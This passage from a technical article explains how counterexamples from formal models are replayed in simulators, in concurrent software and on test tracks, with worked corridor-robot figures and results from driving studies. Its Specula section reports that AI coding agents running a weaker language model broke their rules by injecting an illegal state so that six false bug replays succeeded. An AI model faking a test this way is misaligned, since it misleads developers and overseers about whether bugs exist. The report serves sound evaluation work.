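| Reaction delay $d$ | Stopping distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 1.6 m | Stops 0.4 m short |
| 0.5 s | 2.0 m | Stops just as it reaches the person |
| 0.7 s | 2.4 m | Hits the person at about 1.3 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 3.0 m | Hits the person at 2 m/s |

The last row corresponds to the counterexample. In the model, the robot keeps its full speed for two steps (1.0 s) after the entry. The model therefore predicts a collision that a robot with a delay of 0.3 s avoids comfortably. Because each step lasts 0.5 s, the model cannot represent a delay of 0.3 s.

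The rounding also distorts the braking. In the trace, the robot hits the person at speed 1, which would be 1 m/s, but a physical robot with the same delay would still be moving at 2 m/s because it covers the whole gap before it starts to brake. The error is more worrying for the repaired robot with the fast sensor. That robot keeps full speed for 0.5 s and then, in the model, stops after another 0.5 m, which leaves one cell, or half a metre, between it and the person. Real brakes of the same strength need 1.0 m, so a physical robot with the repair that the checker approved would have no margin.

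The choice of gap matters just as much. For a gap of $D$ metres, contact at speed requires a delay of $d > (D-1.0)/2$ seconds. At 2.5 m, which is still "cell 2 and cell 6", the threshold rises to 0.75 s, and the robot with a delay of 0.7 s stops 0.1 m short. At 1.5 m, the threshold falls to 0.25 s, and even the robot with a delay of 0.3 s hits the person, at about 0.6 m/s. But the door locks when the robot is less than 2.0 m away, so a person can't step out at 1.5 m. A value can lie within its cell's range and still break an assumption that the trace depends on. The allowed gaps run from 2.0 to 2.5 m, and 2.0 m is the hardest for the robot.

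Before the run, the tester should calculate and write down the condition under which the failure should appear. Otherwise, the result is easy to explain away afterwards, whether the robot stops or hits the person. For example, with a gap of 2.0 m, a speed of 2 m/s and braking at 2 m/s², the robot hits the person if its reaction delay is above 0.5 s. The tester then measures the delay separately. If the delay is 0.3 s and the robot stops, this doesn't invalidate the counterexample, since a robot with a delay above 0.5 s would have hit the person. If the delay is 0.3 s and the robot hits the person anyway, the brakes or the floor are worse than assumed.

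### Manoeuvres that take no time in the model

A person can step into a corridor quickly, but a real lane change takes several seconds. In the model by Goyal and colleagues, a lane change happens within a single one-second step. Lanes in that model have no width, so the car has no sideways distance to cover.

A simulated car needs time and distance to change lanes. Goyal and colleagues translate a lane-change step in the trace into a 12 m manoeuvre, with 9 m for the lane change itself because CARLA could not complete one in less at the speeds they used. In the script they print, the car drives at 2 m/s, so the manoeuvre takes six seconds instead of one. The car's next action therefore starts five seconds late, by which time an ego vehicle at its usual 5 m/s has travelled another 25 m.

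For most of those six seconds, the car is also partly in one lane and partly in the other, a position that the model leaves out. This matters because in one of their simulations the ego vehicle ran into a car that had not finished changing lanes. The motorway model that König and colleagues used for Highway Pilot can represent such positions because it lets cars abandon a lane change halfway, but this makes the model larger.

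Goyal and colleagues take some precautions against the mismatch. Their model requires at least six steps between two lane changes by the same car, because a real lane change takes time. They run every trace three times, with the other cars starting 3.5 m behind the ego vehicle in one run, level with it in another and 3.5 m ahead in the third. They also make the regions around the ego vehicle 3 m smaller in each direction in the model than in the program that checks the run. Each car is therefore sent to the middle of a region and still counts if it arrives slightly off target. The corridor tester could do the same by planning for a gap of 2.1 m and accepting anything from 2.0 to 2.2 m.

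### Timetables and triggers

The simplest way to control the other actors is with a fixed timetable. Suppose the robot passes a start line at 2 m/s and the person should step out when it has gone 5 m, leaving a gap of 2.0 m. A timetable has the person step out after 2.5 s. If the robot drives at 1.8 m/s instead, it has gone only 4.5 m by then, and the gap is 2.5 m. A robot with a reaction delay of 0.7 s, which would hit the person at the intended 2.0 m gap, now stops 0.4 m short. The test passes only because the person stepped out too early.

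A trigger based on the robot's position avoids this. The person steps out when the robot is 2.0 m away, regardless of the time, and the same robot travelling at 1.8 m/s makes contact. But it hits the person at only 0.5 m/s, compared with 1.3 m/s when it travels at the intended speed. The trigger corrects the distance but not the robot's speed, so the tester should also set a permitted speed range and discard runs outside it.

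The scripts by Goyal and colleagues have the same weakness as the timetable, although they use distances instead of times. Each car moves on to its next action after driving a set distance, regardless of where the ego vehicle is. In the model the ego vehicle cruised at a constant speed, but when the scripts ran its speed varied by up to 1 m/s either way, and some cars never reached the required position beside it. Goyal and colleagues suggest measuring the distance relative to the ego vehicle instead, but ScenarioRunner, the CARLA module that runs their scripts, had no ready-made condition for that. Outside a simulator, triggers can also fire late.

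### Test agents that react

Once a trigger starts an actor's scripted action, the actor follows the script even if the robot turns round or takes another route. Peleska and colleagues expect this problem to be common with groups of autonomous robots, for which a fixed list of test steps will often fail to reach the situation of interest. Their example is a team of rovers salvaging goods from dangerous ground, where some rovers may get stuck or break down. The test equipment therefore chooses each step during the run, based on what it can observe at that moment.

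A program can also compute the tester's reactions in advance. *Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Bloem, Fey et al., 2018) describes how to compute strategies that set the tester's next action for each possible system response, even when the specification leaves some of the system's behaviour open. On a safety-critical satellite component, these strategies could detect bugs that random testing would probably miss.

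Graebener applies the idea to mobile robots. Each test has a system objective, which the robot knows, and a test objective, which it does not. In one laboratory demonstration, a four-legged robot had to fetch something from a hallway and bring it into the lab. The test objective was for the robot to use both of the lab's doors. After the robot went out through one door, the test locked that door, so the robot had to find the other. If it had left through the other door, the test would have locked that one instead.

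Doors can lock at once, but a moving test agent has to walk to the place it is supposed to block. Graebener finds a plan for such an agent by a counterexample-guided search:

1. An optimiser picks which of the robot's moves to block at each stage, so that every remaining route to the goal passes through the wanted situations. Among the plans that leave the robot the most routes, it prefers those that block the fewest moves.
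2. A synthesis program looks for a way for the agent to block those moves and no others. The agent must not collide with the robot, and it must not cut the robot off from its goal for good.
3. If there is no way to do this, the plan is a counterexample. The search rules it out and goes back to the optimiser, until it finds a plan that works or runs out of plans.

Here, "counterexample" means a test plan that the agent cannot carry out, rather than the usual model-checking sense of a trace in which the system fails.

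Graebener demonstrated the method with two four-legged, dog-sized Unitree A1 robots, one as the system under test and the other as the agent. In the first demonstration, the robot under test had enough fuel for ten moves and had to cross a grid. The test objective was to make it need to refuel. The agent walked along one column, blocked the way across until the other robot turned aside to the refuelling station, and then withdrew. If the robot under test had gone to refuel immediately, the agent would not have had to block it. The optimiser's first plan for this test worked.

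In the second demonstration, the robot had to get from one corner of a grid to the opposite one, and the test objective was for it to visit two marked cells in either order. The robot first took the upper route, through one of the marked cells. The agent then blocked the rest of that route, then the centre of the grid. The robot turned back and reached its goal by the lower route, through the other marked cell. The search rejected eight plans before it found this one.

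These runs are good evidence that a test agent can steer a physical robot into a chosen situation without scripting the robot, but weak evidence that the method finds faults. The robot's high-level controller came from the same synthesis program as the agent's, and it passed both tests. The grids were also small, and Graebener proves that the underlying planning problem is NP-hard.

The most useful part for replaying a counterexample is probably the rule that a correct system must be able to pass the test. In the corridor, a robot moving at 2 m/s will hit a person who steps out less than 1.0 m in front of it even if it reacts instantly, so that test can't show whether the sensor works. The agent's moves also have to stay within the environment model. With the robot at 1.8 m/s, a reactive person could bring the threshold back to 0.5 s by waiting until the gap was about 1.7 m, but the model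 rules this out because the door would have locked by then.

### From a declared scenario to a drivable one

OpenSCENARIO, the best-known standard for writing scenarios down, has two very different versions. One of them, OpenSCENARIO XML, lists actions and triggers step by step, which suits a trace once the tester has chosen the values. Since version 1.1, a file can also contain ranges of values, but Neurohr and colleagues point out that the format has no standard way to relate one range to another, for example to require that one car is slower than the next. A tester who samples each range separately may therefore get combinations in which the events of the trace happen out of order.

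OpenSCENARIO DSL, which followed in 2022, is declarative. The scenario writer states what must be true at the start and end of each manoeuvre, and a tool works out the driving. Scenic, another scenario language, describes scenes with probability distributions. Some teams now skip this kind of specification. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) have one language model write scenarios as structured text and a second criticise them before the simulator runs them. This saves the work of building a formal model, but it produces no trace in which a modelled system fails.

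Like a counterexample, a declarative scenario doesn't specify how to drive from one situation to the next. RoadLogic, the open-source tool by Bartocci and colleagues, works that out. In their main example, one car overtakes another. The overtaking car starts 10 to 20 m behind in the same lane, moves into the lane to the left, gets 1 to 10 m ahead, and finishes in the other car's lane, 5 to 10 m in front of it.

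RoadLogic first turns this description into an automaton whose transitions carry the conditions. A logic solver then looks for a plan on a grid of cells one metre long and one lane wide, using time steps of, for instance, one second. It adds one step at a time until the plan meets all the conditions in order. Built-in rules keep the plan plausible: cars stay on the road, don't stop once they have started, don't change lanes twice in quick succession and don't collide.

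The plan gives each car a list of waypoints with times. A motion planner called FrenetiX drives the cars between them in a simulator, along paths that a real car could follow. Bartocci and colleagues had to modify both the planner and the simulation platform, because both allowed each car only one goal and the platform removed a car once it reached that goal. A monitor then checks the recorded run against the original automaton. If the run doesn't match, RoadLogic discards it and makes a new plan.

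Bartocci and colleagues tried seven descriptions, including following, changing lanes, dodging a parked car and several kinds of overtaking. All ten runs of each matched the description, and most took minutes to produce. But runs of the same description were often nearly identical, because the solver tends to make a new plan by changing only the end of the previous one. They then sampled the starting distances and other limits at random and generated 50 runs of each description. These were much more varied, but some did not match their description and others ran out of time, especially in an overtaking scenario where the slower car had to keep to its lane.

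In one matching run, the rear car moved left and went past, and then the slower car moved left and fell in behind it. This met every condition at the right moment but was not ordinary overtaking. Bartocci and colleagues fixed this by requiring the slower car to stay in its lane. The same problem can occur with a counterexample if the tester keeps only a few key conditions from the trace and the actors meet them in an unintended way.

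Two features of RoadLogic limit its use for replaying failures. Its rules forbid collisions, so if a trace ends in one, RoadLogic could plan it only up to the moment before impact. It also gives waypoints to every vehicle, so the 70 matching runs came from cars that were all following the same plan. A tester would have to remove the waypoints from the vehicle under test, and fewer runs would probably match once that vehicle made its own decisions.

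## Replaying the trace in software and in simulation

The most direct way to replay a trace is to run the system's own code and force it through the same events in the same order. This works best for concurrent software, where several threads or servers run at once and a failure may depend on which acts first. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses AI coding agents to carry out the whole process for large open-source systems, from writing the model to producing the test. These agents are programs that use a large language model to read, write and run code. The tool also relies on TLA+ and its checker TLC.

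### Forcing a trace onto running code

Specula's agents start by collecting invariants, which are properties that must hold in every reachable state. They take these from the code, comments, documentation and old bug reports, and must cite evidence for each one, because a textbook requirement may be wrong for a particular system. For example, MongoDB can report an entry as committed once most of its servers hold it in memory, before saving it to disk. A checker that used the usual rule that committed entries are already on disk would return counterexamples for this intended behavior.

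The agents then write a model of the code and test it by trace validation. They add logging to the code, run it, and record each event with the values of the relevant variables. TLC then checks, one event at a time, whether the model allows the recorded event and ends up with the same values. If not, the agents fix the model or the logging, whichever is wrong.

Trace validation can't detect a model that allows too much, because a recording contains only what the code did. In the model of Kudu, a storage system whose "follower" servers copy a leader's log, an agent got a recording to pass by letting followers overwrite the end of their logs whenever a message arrived. Model checking then showed that, in this model, a delayed message could delete a committed entry. The correct repair lets a follower delete entries only if they conflict with the leader's. Specula therefore also checks every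 repaired model against the invariants.

Once the model passes, TLC searches it for violations, and the agents try to reproduce each one in the real code. They work through four phases and stop at the first that succeeds:

1. They use the system only through the interface that its ordinary clients use.
2. They add pauses between these calls, which controls the order of events from outside.
3. They set up a starting condition that the system could have reached by itself, such as a value left behind by a crash.
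4. They add pauses inside the system's code, which controls the order of its threads.

The instructions forbid agents from loading an illegal state, calling private functions directly or changing the program's logic. Any of these could produce the failure even if the bug doesn't exist, just as scripting the robot's own moves would.

One of the bugs was a deadlock in libgomp, the library that the GCC compiler uses to run programs in parallel. In the trace, one thread finishes its task only after all the others have gone to sleep at a barrier, a point where threads wait for each other. The wake-up call then fails to record that work is pending, so no thread can get past the barrier. This order of events is rare in normal use, but a well-timed pause in that thread makes it happen every time. The bug dates from 2021, and a libgomp developer has confirmed it.

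If all four phases fail, the agents compare a recording of their attempt with the trace. If the model allows a step that the code rules out, the model goes back for repair. If the step looks possible but the agents can't control the conditions it needs, they pass their evidence to the user.

Many counterexamples fail at this stage. Of the violations that reached it, 47.5% were real bugs, and 48.8% came from a mistake in the model or an invariant, even though the models had already passed trace validation. In SONiC, an operating system for network switches, the agents wrote an invariant that a link's two gateways must never both be on standby. They had to revise it four times because the counterexamples were legitimate situations, such as the handover from one gateway to the other.

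Cheng and colleagues ran Specula on 48 systems, where it found 249 bugs and reproduced all of them in the code. They reported 89 to the developers, who have so far confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Specula's agents found 49 of the 249 just by reading the code and writing the model. Model checking found the other 200, half of which had traces of nine steps or fewer. Checking one system took a median of 3.7 hours and cost a median of $57. On five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs, while the same coding agent with only the standard TLA+ tools found three.

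Cheng and colleagues report no false positives, but the agents that look for the bugs also write the tests that confirm them. The 68 confirmations by developers are stronger evidence. With a weaker language model, 39 false bugs reached the replay stage. The agents correctly rejected 33 of them, but for the other six they broke the rules by putting an illegal state into the running system to make the replay succeed. The stronger model used for the main results never did this. It still makes sense for a person to read the test before trusting it.

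A trace is much harder to replay on a robot than in concurrent software. In concurrent software, each step of the trace corresponds to a known place in the code, and usually only the order of the steps matters. A thread can wait for one second or five and the deadlock is the same. A robot travelling at 2 m/s can't wait in cell 4 while the tester gets the person into position, and its next position depends on its brakes, its tyres and the floor, none of which appear in the trace. The tester therefore sets up the situation in a simulator, lets the robot's software run, and checks afterwards whether the events of the trace took place.

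### Monitors and margins

A monitor does this checking by translating the simulator's log into the model's terms and then evaluating the formula. It can report a violation of "the robot never hits the person" at the moment of contact. If there is no contact, it can show only that the property held until the recording ended.

A true-or-false answer does not distinguish a robot that stops a centimetre from a person from one that stops a metre away. Signal temporal logic has a signed margin for this, usually called robustness, which is positive if the property holds and negative if it fails. The margin of a formula comes from the margins of its parts:

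| Formula | Margin |
|---|---|
| $g > c$, for a measured value $g$ and a limit $c$ | $g - c$ |
| $\neg\varphi$ | The margin of φ with its sign reversed |
| $\varphi \wedge \psi$ | The smaller of the two margins |
| $\varphi \vee \psi$ | The larger of the two margins |
| $\mathbf{G}\varphi$ | The smallest margin of φ at any time in the run |
| $\mathbf{F}\varphi$ | The largest margin of φ at any time in the run |

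In the corridor, let $g$ be the distance in metres from the front of the robot to the person, and let the requirement be $\mathbf{G}(g>0)$. If the person steps out at a gap of 2.0 m, the margin is 2.0 m minus the robot's stopping distance. The margin is +0.4 m for a robot with a reaction delay of 0.3 s and −0.4 m for one with a delay of 0.7 s. A delay of 0.5 s gives a margin of exactly zero, which does not determine whether the robot meets the requirement.

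The figure can be negative only if the simulated robot can drive through the person. If the simulated person is solid, $g$ stops at zero and every collision gets about the same score, so impact speed would be a better measure of how bad the collision was. If a requirement limits both distance and speed, someone also has to choose how to scale values such as 0.4 metres and 0.1 metres per second before taking the smaller one.

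Margins help a tester choose the next run. At a gap of 2.5 m, the robot with a delay of 0.7 s passes the test with only 0.1 m to spare, which suggests trying a slightly smaller gap. The same calculation can measure how well a run matched the scenario. If the tester accepts gaps from 2.0 to 2.2 m and the person steps out at 2.15 m, the run matches with a margin of 0.05 m.

### Four possible outcomes

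Every run therefore needs two checks, one for the scenario and one for the property. The motorway study by Goyal and colleagues used a framework called VIVAS, which makes both checks and sorts the runs into four groups. For the corridor, with an accepted gap of 2.0 to 2.2 m, the groups look like this:

| Matched the scenario? | Violated the property? | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The person steps out at 2.1 m, and a robot with a delay of 0.7 s hits them | Report the failure as reproduced and keep the run as a test for future versions |
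| Yes | No | The person steps out at 2.1 m, and a robot with a delay of 0.3 s stops 0.5 m short | Count it as a pass, then repeat it and try the hardest values in the range |
| No | No | The person steps out at 2.5 m, and a robot with a delay of 0.7 s stops 0.1 m short | Do not count it as a pass. Correct the trigger, the chosen values or the model, and run it again |
| No | Yes | The person steps out at 1.5 m, and a robot with a delay of 0.3 s hits them | Investigate it as a separate failure, and find out whether the situation could really occur |

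A tester who checked only for collisions would misinterpret two of these runs. They would take the run at 2.5 m as evidence that the robot is safe, and the run at 1.5 m as a reproduction of the counterexample, even though the locked door rules out a 1.5 m gap.

### 432 runs on a simulated motorway

In the motorway study's witness traces, each of the two other cars can be in any of eight cells around the ego vehicle, which gives 64 arrangements and 4,096 ordered pairs of arrangements. Goyal and colleagues chose 144 pairs, and the model checker found a trace for each in less than 10 seconds on average. They then ran each trace in CARLA from three starting positions, with Interfuser, an AI-based driving program, controlling the ego vehicle. Each simulation took about 3 minutes, and the whole experiment about 22 hours.

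| Starting position of the other cars | Runs | Matched the scenario | Ego vehicle hit a car in front | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m ahead | 144 | 68 | 3 | 2 |
| Level | 144 | 73 | 17 | 4 |
| 3.5 m behind | 144 | 45 | 54 | 19 |
| Scenarios with at least one such run | | 81 | 61 | 25 |

The simulator realised 81 of the 144 scenarios, 61 scenarios led to a collision, and 25 were realised and led to a collision in the same run. The three rows for "both" add up to 25, so each of these scenarios produced a matched collision from only one starting position, and moving the other cars by 3.5 m was enough to prevent it.

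These collisions occurred only when the simulator ran the situations specified by the traces. The traces themselves could not contain a collision because the model requires cars in the same lane to stay more than 7 m apart. In one run, both cars moved in front of the ego vehicle and then started to move left again. Interfuser seems to have misjudged the position of the nearer car, and it kept accelerating for more than two seconds until it hit that car. The model cannot represent this error because it assumes that the ego vehicle always knows where the other cars are. Goyal and colleagues did not compare their scenarios with random traffic, so it is unclear how many of the collisions a simpler method would have found.

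The other 63 scenarios did not take place as planned, mainly because the cars in the simulator move differently from those in the model. The ego vehicle's speed varied, so the other cars sometimes missed their places beside it. The model also limits acceleration to 5.6 m/s² and braking to 4.6 m/s², but some CARLA cars accelerated at up to 12 m/s² and braked at more than 15 m/s². Some of the other cars hit each other while changing lanes.

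A collision can prevent a run from counting as a match. In the run just described, the other cars reached their second arrangement only after the impact, and the run counted as a match because the ego vehicle kept going. If it had stopped, the same collision might have counted as unmatched. This may have happened in some of the 36 scenarios that had only unmatched collisions. Testers replaying a failure trace should judge the match only up to the moment of failure.

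### Four driving programs and four kinds of weather

The longer journal version, *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework* (Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, 2025), tests more software. It uses the same number of scenarios but runs each one in four kinds of weather as well as from three starting positions, for a total of 1,728 runs for each of four driving programs. The cells ahead of the ego vehicle now grow with its braking distance, and the monitor checks a second property, that the ego vehicle reaches a goal 200 m away.

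| Driving program | Scenarios matched, of 144 | Matched with a collision | Runs with a collision, of 1,728 | Runs that missed the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 90 | 32 | 253 | 229 |
| TF++ | 86 | 24 | 228 | 230 |
| TCP | 64 | 1 | 19 | 1,020 |
| LAV | 35 | 5 | 222 | 743 |

TCP did by far the best on collisions, but it stopped whenever another car came alongside and failed to reach the goal in 59% of its runs. This is a well-known problem with checking a safety property without a liveness property. LAV changed lanes unpredictably at the start, which often ruined the planned scenario.

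For Interfuser, the new cells seem to have helped a little. In clear weather, more runs matched when the other cars started ahead or behind, and the same number matched when they started level. But the starting distance had also changed from 3.5 to 4 m.

The effect of the weather is harder to interpret. One scenario led to a collision on a rainy night but not in the other three kinds of weather. This suggests a failure to see the other car, since rain in CARLA affects the cameras but does not make the road slippery. Over all its runs, though, Interfuser had 69 collisions at clear noon and 62 on rainy nights. Each combination was run only once, so it is unclear whether the weather caused that collision or whether repeated runs in the same weather would have given different results.

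### Simulators that don't repeat themselves

Identical runs in CARLA often produce different results. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran 220 scenarios ten times each without changing anything. In 96 of them (43.6%), the number of violations differed between runs. Collisions with other vehicles were among the results that varied most. In one scenario, a neighbouring car sometimes sped ahead and cut in, causing a crash that ended the test. At other times it stayed behind and caused a milder collision from which the ego vehicle recovered.

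The runs nearly always began to differ within the first three sets of sensor readings, so the cause probably lies in how CARLA starts a scenario. MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, gave varying results in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. Osikowicz and colleagues used a different driving program and different scenarios with MetaDrive, so the two simulators can't be compared exactly. MetaDrive also has no pedestrians, which would rule it out for the corridor test.

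Earlier studies found this problem in other set-ups. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports that vehicles and pedestrians in CARLA strayed by up to 59 cm from their average paths. They stayed within 1 cm only if the computer was at most 75% busy and the run ended at the first collision. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) studies how such variation affects automated testing, and a later paper cites figures from it of up to 74% of tests affected in some set-ups. If the corridor simulator varied by 59 cm, a single pass with a margin of 40 cm would prove very little.

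Sometimes the vehicle's own software causes identical simulations to give different results. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the results of 30 identical simulations differed even without sensor noise. One reason was that the parts of the simulation environment ran at their own pace and exchanged messages at slightly different times. Another was that the program that calculated the car's movements did not always return the same answer.

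A tester should try to remove variation that comes only from the simulator but keep variation in the system under test, because the real robot will vary too. Some robot arms, for example, now use AI models that start from random noise each time they choose a movement. Such an arm may fail in one run of a scenario and pass in the next, so the tester has to estimate how often it fails.

### How many repeats are enough

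Suppose that a failure occurs with probability $p$ in each run and that the runs are independent. The chance of missing it in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$, so a tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing it at least once needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

The table shows how long this takes at 3 minutes per run, as in the first motorway study, and at 13 minutes per run, the average for the CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025).

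| Chance of failure in each run | Runs needed | Time at 3 minutes | Time at 13 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 15 minutes | 1.1 hours |
| 20% | 14 | 42 minutes | 3 hours |
| 10% | 29 | 1.5 hours | 6.3 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 15 hours | 65 hours |

A run counts only if it matches the scenario. In the first motorway study, 186 of the 432 runs (43%) matched. At that rate, getting 14 matching runs would take about 33 attempts.

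Ten matching runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which the vehicle caused a collision in 4 of 20 runs. If engineers changed the software and then saw no collision in 20 more runs, the change might still have had no effect. With a true collision rate of 20%, an ineffective change would be followed by 20 clean runs about 1% of the time. But 4 in 20 is also compatible with a true rate of 6%, and 20 clean runs would then happen about 30% of the time.

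Repeated runs can also fail in different ways. A robot might hit the person while driving forwards in one run and while backing away in another. Both runs violate the same property, but they may need different repairs. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) therefore group the failures from repeated runs and pick one group to study. They then remove parts of the test as long as it still produces that kind of failure often enough. On a lift system, a wheeled robot and a robot arm, the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because chance events had less time to interfere. This is another reason to prefer the short traces that breadth-first search returns.

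If a failure recurs when the test is run in a second simulator, a quirk of one simulator is a less likely explanation. If it doesn't recur, either simulator could be the inaccurate one. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) cites earlier comparisons in which failures found in one simulator mostly did not recur in another.

### Replaying one part of the vehicle's software

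Part of a vehicle's software can still be as easy to replay as an ordinary program. Huai and colleagues studied Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Its planning module, which decides where the car should go next, always returns the same plan for the same input. In a full simulation, however, messages from the other modules reach it at slightly different times, so its input changes from run to run.

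Huai and colleagues recorded these messages during 658 simulated collisions, worked out which ones the planner had used for each plan, and fed them back to the planner alone. This reproduced the faulty plan behind every collision, every time. Each rerun of the whole simulation reproduced between 86% and 91% of the collisions, and only 471 (72%) recurred in all nine reruns.

This method needs a recording of a run that has already failed, so it can't establish whether a counterexample from a model would lead to a collision. Once developers have a recording, they can examine the bad decision repeatedly without waiting for the simulator to produce it again. After they change the planner, the test can show that the old plan no longer appears, but they have to rerun the full simulation to find out whether the new plan avoids the collision.

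## Replaying the failure on a test track or a real robot

A simulated run takes a few minutes of computer time, but a run on a test track needs a vehicle, a stretch of closed road and a crew. *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (Steimle, Weber and Maurer, 2021) cites a calculation of $10^{31}$ possible test cases for one set of driving scenarios. A method for reducing that number still left 120 million, far more than a track crew could run at perhaps 25 a day.

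Steimle and colleagues therefore recommend simulation wherever its results are "sufficiently valid", meaning accurate enough for the purpose of the test. For the corridor robot, a simulator with realistic brakes and a crude model of the person would be enough to measure stopping distances, but not to find out whether a neural network recognises somebody in dark clothing. Physical runs are always few, so it matters which ones the tester chooses. They are most useful where the tester doubts the simulator.

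### Choosing the runs

Nobody can reproduce a simulated situation exactly on a track, so a failure that depends on exact numbers will probably disappear there. It is safer to pick a failure that still happens when the numbers change slightly. The corridor robot with a reaction delay of 0.7 s needs 2.4 m to stop. If the tester plans for the person to step out at a gap of 2.1 m, the robot will still hit them at 2.0 or 2.2 m, but with a planned gap of 2.35 m, an error of 10 cm can turn the collision into a near miss.

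The tester also needs runs that should not fail:

| Test | Planned gap | Predicted margin | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 2.1 m | −0.3 m | Reproducing the collision |
| Marginal | 2.5 m | +0.1 m | Finding out whether the real boundary is where the simulator puts it |
| Safe | 3.5 m | +1.1 m | Confirming that the robot can stop at all |

Without the safe test, a robot with a disconnected brake cable would look like a successful reproduction of the counterexample.

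### A hesitating pedestrian at GoMentum Station

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) chose tests this way for a full-sized car. They found the failures by searching in simulation rather than with a model checker. The study is therefore evidence about how well simulation results carry over to a track, but not about whether a formal model can predict what happens in a simulator.

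The track was GoMentum Station in Concord, California. The team drove around it with laser scanners and cameras and built a detailed copy of its streets for the LGSVL driving simulator. In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and then walks on. The pedestrian walks in a straight line at 1 m/s. The scenario varies in how long the pedestrian waits before setting off, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate.

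The team wrote the scenario in Scenic, with a probability distribution for each number. A tool called VerifAI sampled values from these distributions, ran each combination in the simulator with Apollo driving the car, and calculated the margin of the property

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{dist} > 2.5\text{ m})$$

"dist" is the distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian. The car's centre is 2.1 m from the front bumper and 0.95 m from each side, so under this limit the pedestrian's centre can be as close as 0.4 m to the bumper but must be at least 1.55 m from the side.

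About 2% of the 1,294 simulated tests violated the property. Most failures formed one cluster on a plot of waiting time against walking distance. Others occurred at long waiting times, but the track equipment could not easily produce them. Fremont and colleagues chose seven tests: two failures from the cluster (F1 and F2), three marginal tests that passed but lay close to failures (M1 to M3), and two safe tests surrounded by other safe ones (S1 and S2).

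### The dummy and the countdown

On the track, a jointed, padded dummy designed to look like a person to the car's sensors took the pedestrian's place. A motor pulled it across the road on a low platform. Unlike a reactive test agent, the dummy followed its programmed path whatever the car did. That suits a pedestrian who ignores the car, but a real pedestrian might jump back.

The crew wanted the dummy to start moving when the car reached a certain distance. The manufacturer confirmed that the dummy's platform couldn't do this, and starting it by hand was inaccurate because someone had to judge the distance. The crew therefore rewrote the scenario, both in the simulator and on the track, so that the dummy started a set time after the car began to move. On the track, a crew member started a countdown when the car moved off and released the dummy when the countdown reached zero.

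This is a timetable, so it does not depend on the car's speed. It was good enough for a pedestrian who takes several seconds to cross, but it would not be for the corridor, where the accepted gap of 2.0 to 2.2 m lasts only a tenth of a second at 2 m/s.

About eight people spent half a day setting up the scenario and calibrating the equipment, then another half-day doing about 25 runs. That comes to roughly two and a half person-hours per run, excluding data analysis.

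### Results of the 23 runs

The track results, with unsafe distances in bold, were as follows:

| Test | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distance in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | **2.06**, **2.24**, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | **2.44**, 3.24, **1.58**, **2.24** m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 m | 0 of 5 |
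| M3 | 5.85 m | **1.94**, 6.36, 5.73 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight runs of predicted failures were unsafe, and the car hit the dummy in one of them, the first run of F1. Of the 15 runs of tests that had passed in simulation, 14 were safe.

The unsafe run among those 15 was a run of M3, which had kept a greater distance in simulation than S1. Fremont and colleagues had classed M3 as marginal because nearby tests failed. A single run is weak evidence, but it supports judging a test by the results of nearby tests as well as by its own margin. S1 also came close to failing once, at 2.79 m.

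The distances are a poor guide to how serious each run was. The collision happened at 2.06 m, while in the third run of F2 the dummy came within 1.58 m of the car's centre without contact. A car is much longer than it is wide, so a pedestrian beside it can be nearer to its centre than one it has just hit. Measuring from surface to surface would avoid this, and Fremont and colleagues planned to do so.

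### Different faults behind the same violation

The team replayed the car's logs in Dreamview, a program that displays what Apollo perceived, predicted and planned. They suggest a cause for each of the six unsafe runs:

- In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The car had braked at first, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy stood in the road.
- In one run of F2, Apollo detected the pedestrian but wrongly predicted that they would walk around the car.
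- In the other four runs, Apollo kept switching between giving way to the pedestrian and passing in front of them.

F1 and F2 each failed for different reasons in different runs. An engineer who repaired the detection fault after seeing the collision would not have fixed F1's other failure. The crew should therefore save the vehicle's internal data as well as its path.

### Measuring the distance between two trajectories

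A track run can differ from its simulation because the crew staged a slightly different situation, or because the simulator responds differently to the same situation. To separate these causes, Fremont and colleagues ran each test five more times in the simulator, using the values that had occurred on the track. A perfect simulator would have reproduced the recorded trajectory. They could compare only four track runs this way because the others had no accurate GPS record.

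The simulated and real trajectories had similar shapes but did not coincide. Apollo would not start from the recorded position, so the team had to move the simulated car slightly. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not fully model the slight uphill slope.

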